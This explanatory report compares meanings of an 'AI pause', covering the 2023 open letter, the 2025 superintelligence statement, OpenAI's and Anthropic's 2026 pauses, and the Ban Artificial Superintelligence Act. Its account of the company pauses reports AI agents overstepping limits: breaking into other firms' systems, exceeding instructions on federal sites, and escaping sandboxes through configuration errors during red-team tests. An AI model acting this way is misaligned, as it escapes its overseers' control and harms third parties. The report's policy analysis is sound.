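# What counts as an AI pause: criteria for comparing legislative proposals

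## What "pause" has meant in AI policy since 2023

An AI pause is, loosely, a temporary halt to some part of the work of building more capable AI. The phrase entered public debate in March 2023, when a campaigning organisation asked AI companies to stop training their largest systems for six months. Many of the same campaigners now call for an outright ban, while companies use "pause" for breaks of about two weeks in parts of their own work. In 2026 the idea reached the US Congress, where several bills would halt or slow some, but not all, AI development. A law can interrupt the making of an AI model at several steps, and whether a bill counts as a pause depends on which of them it stops.

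### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most are large language models, which produce text, computer code and commands to other software. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude) and Google.

A developer first buys or rents many thousands of specialised chips, which a data centre houses, powers and connects so that they can work on one calculation together. The developer uses these chips for *pre-training*. The model is a huge set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in a stretch of text and predicts the next fragment of a word, and the training program shifts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely. After trillions of fragments, the model has its general abilities. The news site UA.News, in *A six-week pause and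 a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), calls pre-training the most expensive and time-consuming stage, though this is less certain than it was because developers now spend heavily on the next stage.

That next stage is further training, called *post-training*. Some of it uses examples of good answers. Much of the rest is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the parameters to favour whatever scored well. During these attempts the model runs code and uses tools, and in some set-ups it can reach the internet, so it can do damage during training, before anyone outside the company uses it. Developers try to keep such runs inside *sandboxes*, computing environments that the model is supposed to be unable to get out of.

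Staff then test the finished or half-finished model in *evaluations* and use it inside the company to write code and do research. Running a model without changing its parameters is called *inference*. Release to customers comes last and can be partial. *Path to Astra* (2026), for example, describes OpenAI's plan to give only a small group of testers the most advanced cybersecurity functions of its flagship model, Astra, at first. These stages overlap. While selling one model, a developer may be pre-training its successor and running dozens of smaller experiments, so stopping one stage can leave the others running.

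To single out the biggest models, lawmakers and campaigners often use *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten: 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. For pre-training there is a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of text fragments in training)

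Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion fragments of text therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 operations, or 6 × 10^24. This total is only a rough guide to the model's ability. Better methods produce a stronger model with the same compute, and a model can also perform better when its operator lets it work longer on each question, which doesn't add to the training total.

### The 2023 letter: six months, and only the largest models

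OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, 31,810 by the Institute's count, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange such a pause quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit.

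The signatories said they were not calling for a pause on AI development in general. The Institute repeated the point nine days later in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which said that research could continue, products could stay on the market, and the request concerned "a very small pool of actors". The measure that gave the AI pause its name was therefore already partial, since it covered only training above a certain level of power.

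That level was less clearly defined. The letter's wording is "more powerful than GPT-4", while the FAQ's is "larger than GPT-4". These are different tests, since a smaller model with better training can outperform a larger one. The Future of Life Institute addressed this by using compute as a measure. It wrote that most researchers agreed that the total computation in a training run was, at the time, a good proxy for the power of the resulting model, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it didn't specify one. Outsiders could not have worked out a number from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report either, because the report omitted the model's training compute.

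The obvious objection was that other countries would catch up. The Institute replied that six months was too short for that. But in the same FAQ it conceded that the coordination and new governance it hoped for would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The proposal therefore relied on the words "at least" to allow enough time for that work, but a longer pause would weaken the Institute's reply about other countries catching up. The Institute also offered the letter as a way to channel political will, a more modest aim that six months might serve. Its precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which agreed on rules under which research could continue after scientists had halted certain experiments.

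No leading lab announced the pause, and no government imposed the moratorium. In December 2023 Google presented Gemini Ultra, which outscored GPT-4 on most of the tests for which Google published results.

### The 2025 statement: no date, and a system nobody had built

The Institute's next large campaign went further. The Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025, calls in a single sentence for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it. The full wording is in the Institute's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*.

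Observers used different terms for the statement. The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, called it a "moratorium" in its *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. Bloomberg used "ban" in the headline *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). A scientist who had signed the statement said in Asia Times that it was a call for a global ban and "not a call for a temporary pause, as we saw in 2023". The statement's phrase "not lifted before" allows for an end without guaranteeing one. It describes a long pause to readers who expect scientists to reach consensus in a few years, but a ban to those who think consensus unlikely.

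The technology to be stopped had also changed. The 2023 letter measured systems against a model that people could use and test. Superintelligence, which Bloomberg described as AI vastly more capable than humans, did not exist, and the statement contains no test for recognising work towards it. A developer could accept the prohibition and keep training stronger models, claiming each time that the new model was not superintelligence. On a stricter reading, "development" could include the whole research programme of a company that aims at superintelligence, and the statement would then stop far more than the 2023 letter.

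The coalition was unusually wide, including Steve Bannon, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and, by the Center for AI Safety's count, five Nobel laureates. The newsletter reported over 50,000 signatures, and the Future of Life Institute later listed 134,015. No government has enacted the prohibition, but the demand has since reached Congress in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026, which contains both a ban and a pause.

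### What the companies stopped in 2026

In the summer of 2026, "pause" began to refer to companies' decisions about their own models. In July, OpenAI agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, during a test of hacking skill. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in the company's own safety rules. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 7 August 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused Astra's development and would likely delay its release. Axios said this was perhaps the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

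OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes several stops of different scope. Directly after the July incident, the company cut off inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon reopened a restricted route for running code, then let workloads back one by one. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued in order to produce evidence that the models behaved as intended. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. Neither account mentions a stop on pre-training.

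OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security work, but gave no figure for the delay. Headlines made the pause sound broader than it was. For example, the title of Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) could equally describe a complete halt. OpenAI announced the two-week pause after it had ended.

A second pause followed in September. An Associated Press report, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), presented the decision alongside a 25 September disclosure that OpenAI agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one case, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Reuters later gave a different cause in a report that The Straits Times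 ran as *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), saying that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The dates fit the Reuters account better. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference of its frontier models on 1 October, which the company said was 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start on 20 September, five days before the disclosure about government sites.

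OpenAI had promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and the company itself decided when it had met that condition. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in OpenAI's configuration, and the company made repairs before it restarted training. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times noted that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

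These pauses stopped the activity that the 2023 letter sought to stop, but otherwise had little in common with its proposal. The letter called for all key actors to pause together, publicly and verifiably. OpenAI paused alone, told the public late, and decided for itself when to resume. It expects to have to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge.

Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios. Its reasoning concerned what happens when one developer stops while others continue. The Future of Life Institute had hoped to remove that competitive pressure by having every lab stop at once. Anthropic took a narrower step on 30 November, when it postponed the pre-training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. No government ordered these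 steps. When the heads of both companies called for a slowdown in September, President Trump answered that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", the Los Angeles Times reported.

### Two freezes that stop no AI development

In American politics, "AI moratorium" often means a freeze on state regulation of AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing their own laws on AI models and systems for ten years. The Senate struck the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. A three-year version appeared in June 2026 in the draft of the Great American AI Act. Such a moratorium restricts state governments but does not limit what developers can train. Its supporters argue that a patchwork of state rules holds the industry back, so they expect a moratorium to speed up development, if it affects the pace at all.

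In the EU, "pause" has also meant a delay to regulation. The AI Act came into force in 2024 with duties that start in stages, and companies that found the timetable too tight asked for a pause, meaning a later start. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law took effect that month and delayed the duties for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. These duties were due to start from August 2026 and now begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Until then, developers may build and sell these systems without meeting them.

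## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: one bill with a ban and a pause

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would restrict which models developers can train, unlike a freeze on state laws or a delay in when European ones take effect. Its sponsors are Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The bill would permanently ban one kind of AI, which nobody has built, and temporarily stop work on another, which companies already sell.

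Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026, before publishing its text. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence. According to *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Between the announcement and the introduction, the sponsors reworded the definition on which the ban depends.

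### The permanent ban

The ban forbids any person or company from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. It also covers acquiring and distributing such a system, as Tom's Guide reported in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, so a company could not avoid the ban by buying a model that someone else built. The ban is stricter than the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which set conditions for lifting its prohibition, because it has no end date and no such conditions. Congress would have to pass another law to lift it, as Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

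A system counts as superintelligence if it meets either of two tests. One compares its abilities with those of people, and the other is whether it could destroy or disempower humanity. The sponsors have published two wordings of this definition, first in Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and then in their 23 September press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted.

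| | 3 September summary | 23 September release |
|---|---|---|
| Level of ability | "match or exceed" human performance | "exceeds" human performance |
| Breadth | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Hidden ability | includes systems that "can easily be modified" to reach that level | no such phrase |
| Threat to humanity | able to "plan and execute" its disempowerment | able to "destroy or disempower" it |
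| Threat to government | "overthrowing or undermining" the US government | "overthrowing" the federal government |

The changes in the first two rows make the ban narrower. Suppose a regulator lists twenty domains of mental work, and a new model beats people in eight, equals them in seven and does worse in five. Under the earlier wording, the model matches or exceeds people in fifteen domains, which is surely a broad range, so the ban applies. Under the later wording, only the eight domains where it beats people count. That is fewer than half, so the model is legal unless it is dangerous enough to meet the other test.

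In effect, the sponsors removed artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI roughly as capable as a person, from the first test. On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, Axios reported. Anyone who believed him could have read the summary as a ban on a product that had just gone on sale. The later wording is closer to ordinary usage, in which superintelligence is AI that surpasses both current models and AGI, as Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes it.

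The differences in the other rows are less certain, because the 23 September release is a shortened account of the bill. For example, the release omits the words "plan and execute", but they appear in an Associated Press report of the same day, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). So the bill may still cover systems that someone could easily modify. If it doesn't, a developer could stop just short of the bill's definition and leave the last round of training to a customer. The change to "exceeds" and "most" is more certain, since The Standard gives nearly the same wording for the House bill.

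The wording of the definition would make little difference for new models at first, because the pause stops the training of every model above a size limit, whether or not it is superintelligent. The definition matters for models already on the market, which the pause largely leaves alone, and for whatever developers build after the pause ends.

### The pause

The pause applies to "advanced" AI systems. The Standard reported that the House bill generally defines these as systems whose training used at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations. Integer operations are arithmetic on whole numbers, and floating-point operations are arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. Counting both prevents a developer from avoiding the limit by switching from one to the other. The example model in the first section used about 6 × 10^24 operations, so it falls below the limit. With twice as much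 training text, it would need about 1.2 × 10^25, and the pause would apply. Landes gives the threshold as "more than" 10^25, but a training run is unlikely to use exactly that many operations.

The secretary of a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But as chips get cheaper, more companies will pass any fixed threshold with fairly ordinary models, which is a reason to raise it. If the secretary may raise the threshold as well as lower it, he or she could shrink the pause considerably without ending it.

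While the pause lasts, nobody may train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that is still unreleased. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model to some purpose. These restrictions go well beyond the 2023 letter, which concerned only training, and beyond OpenAI's pause of August 2026, which let smaller training runs continue. The bill would make such runs on a covered model illegal. If "modify" and "fine-tune" are taken literally, developers could not even repair a safety flaw in a model that millions of people are using, so an exception for repairs would be important.

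The bill would still let developers train smaller models and keep selling released ones unchanged. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he hoped for "medical breakthroughs". The 10^25 threshold partly supports him, since specialised scientific models, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, usually need far less compute. Tom's Guide concluded that the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. The larger ones, however, would stay at the version they had reached when the law took effect.

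The pause has no fixed end date. According to the sponsors' release, it lasts until a regulator is "up and running" and has established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The Standard describes a stricter condition in the House bill, which requires the department to be fully staffed and to have made its safety rules. Agencies can work for years with vacancies, so the difference between "running" and "fully staffed" could decide when developers may resume. Either condition depends on the president nominating a secretary, the Senate confirming one and Congress funding the staff, so an administration that disliked the department could not end the pause by neglecting it.

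### After the pause: permission at two points

An approval requirement with at least two stages would replace the pause. Roll Call reported that a company would submit a plan to the department before development and would need final approval before public deployment. Tom's Guide describes a government authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying models and says a company could later lose that authorisation.

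During the pause, a company cannot start training a model above the threshold. Afterwards, it can start with permission from a department that monitors frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle" and inspects powerful models before release. If the department rejects its plan, the company still cannot start, as during the pause, but its competitors may be training their own models.

The department would be a cabinet-level department, advised by a board of AI experts. It could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban.

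### Banned capabilities

Some of the bill's prohibitions concern particular abilities, whatever the system's general level of capability. The bill bans AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", a phrase Casar highlighted in his call with reporters. Roll Call's examples are an AI's ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons (help people design weapons they otherwise could not), to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. In the sponsors' release, Casar added the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", or recursive self-improvement, and said the bill would halt it immediately. The 3 September summary adds subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks.

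The strictness of these clauses is less clear. Roll Call calls the provision a ban, Tom's Guide writes that the bill would "restrict" such systems, and according to the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. These accounts are compatible if a system is illegal while it has a dangerous capability and becomes legal once the developer removes that capability.

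That condition would be hard to meet for deception, though, because almost any capable language model can write a convincing lie when a user asks for one. Read literally, the precursor ban would therefore be much wider than the ban on superintelligence and would cover products now on sale. The sponsors seem more concerned about models that deceive the people responsible for controlling them, but a court would need something in the text to support that narrower reading.

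The clause on AI research has a similar gap. Casar's phrase "instead of humans" suggests the prohibition starts when AI takes over work it now helps with, but it isn't clear how much a human must still contribute for the research to stay legal.

### Penalties

A company that violates or tries to circumvent the bans or the pause would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (MeriTalk, 2026) describes this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Tom's Guide reported that the government could also seize intellectual property and assets associated with a violation. These could include an AI developer's models.

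Certain company decision-makers, and people acting outside any company, would face fines and up to 20 years in prison if they violate the law recklessly. In American criminal law, recklessness means roughly that someone knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that the defendant intended to build superintelligence. Other people could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry, according to The Standard. In their own summary, the sponsors compare the prison terms with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, although Landes attributes that comparison to press coverage.

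### The sponsors' case

Sanders and Casar base their case for the bill on incidents from summer 2026 and on the companies' own promises. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, lists cases in which AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other companies' systems, and adds that people have used AI to create new viruses. It also cites 2025 promises by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if their technology outran their ability to operate it safely, and a similar commitment Anthropic made in 2023. The sponsors present the bill as a way to hold the companies to these commitments.

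Sanders's office added that none of the companies had taken "meaningful steps" to back up their promises. That was too strong in the case of OpenAI, given its August pause. But OpenAI had set the terms of that pause itself, and Anthropic had since withdrawn its commitment. The record supports a more limited claim, that a company can drop such a promise whenever it likes. Casar told reporters that letting voluntary commitments rest on a company's own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

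In a Senate floor speech on 2 December, Sanders himself compared AI with other industries, saying that the health department would shut down a restaurant that made its customers ill (Common Dreams, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026). The comparison supports inspection and approval better than it supports the pause, because a health department closes the restaurant at fault and lets the others stay open. To justify stopping everyone at once, Sanders relies on the size of the possible harm. He cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI leads to human extinction within a few decades, according to the Hindustan Times article *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*.

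The bill also has supporters inside the companies it would restrain, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times. Scholz, who was not speaking for his employer, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. A few signatures don't show how common such views are among AI staff, but they make it harder to dismiss the bill as the work of people who don't know the technology.

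### Objections and replies

There is no agreed test for superintelligence. Neither of the September wordings specifies what the domains are or whether the human standard is the average adult or the best expert in each field. Current models already outperform most people at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. The second part of the definition is even harder to apply, because evaluators cannot let a system try to overthrow a government and must infer the ability from lesser signs, such as skill at hacking or persuasion. The threat of prison might lead developers to avoid work that the ban allows. A court might also refuse to enforce the criminal penalties, because US constitutional law does not allow criminal statutes so vague that people cannot tell what they forbid.

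The bill's design provides a partial answer. Checking the 10^25 threshold only requires counting operations, and some of the precursor clauses concern abilities that evaluators already try to measure, including help with weapons. The new department and its expert board could write tests for the rest. This works well for the pause, which doesn't rely on the definition of superintelligence, but it would leave officials to decide much of what Congress had prohibited under the permanent ban.

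Another objection is that the bill would deprive people of useful technology. Tom's Guide says the bill could slow the release of more powerful tools, depending on how the government carried it out. Casar's reply about medical breakthroughs holds for specialised systems below the threshold, but it is weaker for scientists who work with large general models, which would stop improving during the pause.

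Sanders said on 2 December that he was "not a Luddite", and he conceded that the experts' fears might be misplaced. He would still "rather be safe than sorry", as Giella quotes him in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). He answered the charge of alarmism by saying that his critics ask the public to trust the billionaires who own the AI companies. That argument is about who should decide and leaves open how much benefit would be lost in a pause.

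Not everyone who fears superintelligence supports the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Three weeks earlier he had urged President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to reach an enforceable, verifiable deal on AI.

Steinhauser's preference for a deal raises the problem of development abroad. Critics argue that if only American companies stop, the United States becomes less competitive while others continue. Trump describes AI as a race with China. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said the week Sanders introduced the bill. The Standard reported that his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models.

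The sponsors' answer is the international part of the bill, which would make it US policy to seek agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies and use export controls to keep others from building it. The new department would work with the State Department on these efforts. Sanders also urged Trump to discuss a ban with Xi, who was in Washington that week. But the domestic pause would not depend on a treaty, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory pause on those terms.

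If superintelligence would escape the control of whoever built it, as Sanders fears, a country gains nothing by building it first, and a ban makes sense even if China doesn't join. This argument applies less easily to the pause, because models above 10^25 operations include ordinary commercial products, and a country does gain something by leading in those. To defend the pause on its own, the sponsors have to argue that further work on such models is already too dangerous without rules, and they cite the summer's break-ins as evidence.

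### After the November elections

Neither version has left committee. The House bill is with the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform and the Senate bill with the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. In September the Los Angeles Times said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original House backer of the bill, called for a pause, regulation and a superintelligence ban to top the Democratic agenda from "day 1".

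Her party's leaders have not committed to that. Lau and colleagues write that it is still unclear what form the Democrats' work on AI will take. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House, had declined to rule out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Other members are working on narrower AI bills.

Ending a filibuster in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, four more than the Democrats will have. Trump could also veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. The bill would therefore need either Trump's consent or the votes of many Republicans.

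Sanders hopes that public opinion will move them. In his floor speech he called AI a "national emergency" and said that 46 of 47 communities had voted in the midterms to restrict new data centres. Landes counts about 33 restrictive measures passed out of roughly 45, and argues that voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. A vote against a local data centre is weak evidence of support for a pause in AI development. A Politico poll that Giella cites is more relevant, although the question was not about this bill. It found that about two in three Americans see at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

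Bills that have not passed by the end of this Congress, on 3 January 2027, will expire. Common Dreams reported that Sanders plans to reintroduce his in the next Congress, where it would have a new number and perhaps new wording. The sponsors changed the central definition within three weeks in September, so the threshold, the list of forbidden activities and the exit condition will all need checking against the new text.

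## Four tests for calling a law a pause

Journalists described the temporary part of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in different ways. Scripps News reported in consecutive sentences that Sanders wants to "hit pause" and that his bill would "freeze" development (*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). The Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, wrote that the bill aims to "dramatically slow down" AI development. Both "freeze" and "slow down" are fair descriptions, since the bill would stop training above a size limit and leave smaller models alone.

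Congress has never defined an AI pause. The four tests below are this report's own way of comparing bills. The campaigners, researchers and executives whose views follow do not use these names, but each test covers something they disagree about.

- Prohibition test: a law is a pause if it temporarily forbids a defined step of AI development that would otherwise happen.
- Frontier test: a law is a pause only if nobody bound by it may build a system more capable than today's best.
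- Effect test: a law is a pause if AI progress falls well below the baseline, meaning the progress developers would have made without the law.
- Label test: a law is a pause if its sponsors call it one.

"Temporarily" means that the law itself specifies the date or event that ends it. "Would otherwise happen" excludes a halt to something nobody was about to do. For example, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Pause For Thought* (2023) that most people expected AI companies to need more than six months of preparation before training their next big models. If so, the six-month halt in the 2023 letter would have stopped very little.

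"Bound by it" limits the frontier test to developers under the law's jurisdiction, so an American law could pass the test even while a Chinese company overtakes everyone. "Well below" needs a numerical threshold, and although any number is arbitrary, the examples here use half the baseline.

### Four invented bills

Imagine four bills, each of which applies to every developer in the United States.

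- The training halt forbids anyone, for two years, to train a general-purpose model that would match or beat the best one on sale when the law takes effect. Its sponsors call it a pause.
- The licensing bill forbids anyone to train such a model without a regulator's permission. It has no end date, and the regulator has no deadline for answering. Its sponsors call it a safety standard.
- The data-centre halt stops the construction of large new data centres for two years. Its sponsors call it an AI pause.
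- The reporting bill requires developers to notify a regulator 30 days before they start a frontier training run. Its sponsors call it a transparency law.

| | Prohibition test | Frontier test | Effect test | Label test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training halt | yes | yes, if only models count | very likely, while it lasts | yes |
| Licensing bill | no | no | depends on the regulator | no |
| Data-centre halt | doubtful | no | not at first | yes |
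| Reporting bill | no | no | no | no |

The training halt comes closest to what most people would picture as a pause, but under this bill a company could still sell a noticeably stronger product without training anything, by giving an existing model better tools or more time for each question. Whether the bill then fails the frontier test depends on whether "system" includes the software around the model.

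The licensing bill's effect depends almost entirely on how the regulator runs it. If the regulator approves each application within a week, the law changes little. If the regulator never answers, nobody trains a frontier model, and the bill is stricter than the training halt, which ends after two years. It would still fail the prohibition test, because the text allows anyone with a licence to train and has no provision for ending the requirement.

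Alexander's example of this danger is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which issued no new construction permits from the late 1970s until 2012. He exaggerates when he writes that the commission prevented any nuclear plant from being built in the United States between 1975 and 2023, since utilities finished dozens of reactors in those years, many of them begun earlier. Rising costs and weak demand were also major causes of the gap in permits, so it is hard to say how much of it was due to the regulator. It would be similarly hard to isolate the effect of AI licences if developers were short of money or chips.

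In 2026, AI companies faced restrictions a little like those in the licensing bill. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models went offline for several weeks so that the company could comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. These temporary stops on products came from standing rules, so a search only for bills with "pause" in the title would miss them.

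The data-centre halt passes the label test only because its sponsors call it a pause. It is temporary and well defined, but it stops the construction of buildings where developers may later train models. The table lists it as "doubtful" because construction could count as a step of AI development or only as an input to one. The halt's effect would also come late, since developers would keep training in existing data centres. Large sites take a long time to build, so the shortage might be worst after the halt had expired.

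The reporting bill fails all four tests. Developers must wait 30 days after giving notice before they start a training run, which is a kind of temporary prohibition. But preparing a large run takes longer than that, and a developer can give notice while preparing, so the bill delays nothing. If the notice period were a year, the same bill would be a pause on each new run.

Counting the tests a bill passes is a poor way to rank it. The data-centre halt passes one test, perhaps two, and the licensing bill may pass none, but a slow regulator could make the licensing bill much more restrictive than the halt.

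### What people meant by a pause in 2023

Most of these problems came up in a September 2023 debate that Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good, including by reducing risks from AI. According to Alexander, everyone involved thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world, but they could not agree on what they meant by "pause". David Manheim, a participant, wrote afterwards that his biggest surprise was "how misleading the terms being used were". He thought many opponents were arguing against something its supporters had never proposed.

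There was some agreement that in a successful pause, governments would ban models above a certain level, for example those using more training compute than GPT-4, and enforce the ban by tracking high-performance chips. Smaller models could continue, perhaps under a regulator. This is close to the frontier test, with compute as a proxy for capability. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, pointed out that developers would get around any such limit with projects that are legal on a technicality, such as models with fewer parameters than GPT-4 that use them more efficiently.

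Alexander sorted the positions into five groups. One, a *simple pause*, is a halt for six months or some longer fixed period. The organisers could not find anyone to defend it, although many participants had signed the 2023 letter that asked for it. Alexander called the letter a compromise that people signed to support one of the stronger positions behind it.

A *surgical pause* is a similar halt, timed to start just before someone builds dangerous AI. Its supporters want to wait until then because researchers who study how to control AI learn more from advanced models than from weak ones. The halt would last about as long as the lead over less careful rivals. If China were two years behind, Alexander wrote, the right length would be 1.9999 years. But perhaps nobody will know when AI is about to become dangerous, or how long the lead is.

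Manheim preferred a *regulatory pause*, which lasts until governments have set up an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration to examine frontier models. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is of this kind. Rob Bensinger defended a *total stop*. The argument for it is that AI might deceive any regulator or be too dangerous even to test. The last option is *no pause*, which is Belrose's position.

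One could place these five positions on a spectrum of slowdowns, from no pause to a total stop. This helps with the main fault of the prohibition test, which sorts every law into yes or no. It also fits the licensing bill, which could fall almost anywhere on the spectrum. But a single spectrum leaves out timing. A six-month simple pause and a six-month surgical pause would slow development by the same amount but might differ greatly in value, because the surgical pause would come when researchers could use it. The order of the positions isn't fixed either. Alexander thought that cautious regulators might slow progress "by orders of magnitude or stop completely", and a regulatory regime that did so for fifty years would hold back development more than a total stop that collapsed after five.

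The participants also disagreed about how long a "temporary" pause would last. Matthew Barnett warned that a pause might last much longer than its designers intended, citing moratoria that began as temporary and became permanent, such as the ban on above-ground nuclear tests. Alexander expected the opposite problem. He thought even a total stop might hold for only a few decades, because chips and training methods would keep improving until people could train advanced AI on ordinary computers. The prohibition test can rely only on a law's text, which shows how long the law is meant to last but may be a poor guide to how long it does last.

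Any claim about a slowdown needs a date, because the slowdown may not last. In Alexander's account of the case against a simple pause, chip makers would keep improving their products while training was halted. Developers would use the better chips as soon as the halt ended, and progress would jump. He called this "compute overhang". If developers caught up completely within a year, a one-year halt would pass the effect test at its end and fail it twelve months later.

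### Company promises with a restart condition

Evan Hubinger (2023), in *RSPs are pauses done right*, argued that pause campaigners should instead support Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs). An RSP is a company's own rules about how capable a model it can safely handle with its current protections. Under the policies Hubinger wanted, a company would stop building more powerful models once its models reached certain abilities, and resume when it had met certain safety targets. Hubinger disclosed that he worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy.

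Hubinger argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and can ask companies and governments to write that condition into a responsible scaling policy (RSP). Anyone without such a condition, he argued, wants a stop and should say so. He sympathized with that position but thought it unrealistic, partly because companies and governments would have to give up benefits they already had. He thought they would agree more easily to limits on future models.

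Requiring a resumption condition, in Hubinger's sense, helps separate a pause from a ban, but it excludes the simplest kind of pause, one with a fixed length. A two-year halt ends after two years whether or not anyone has become safer. Most people would still call that a pause, and it also counts as one under the prohibition test.

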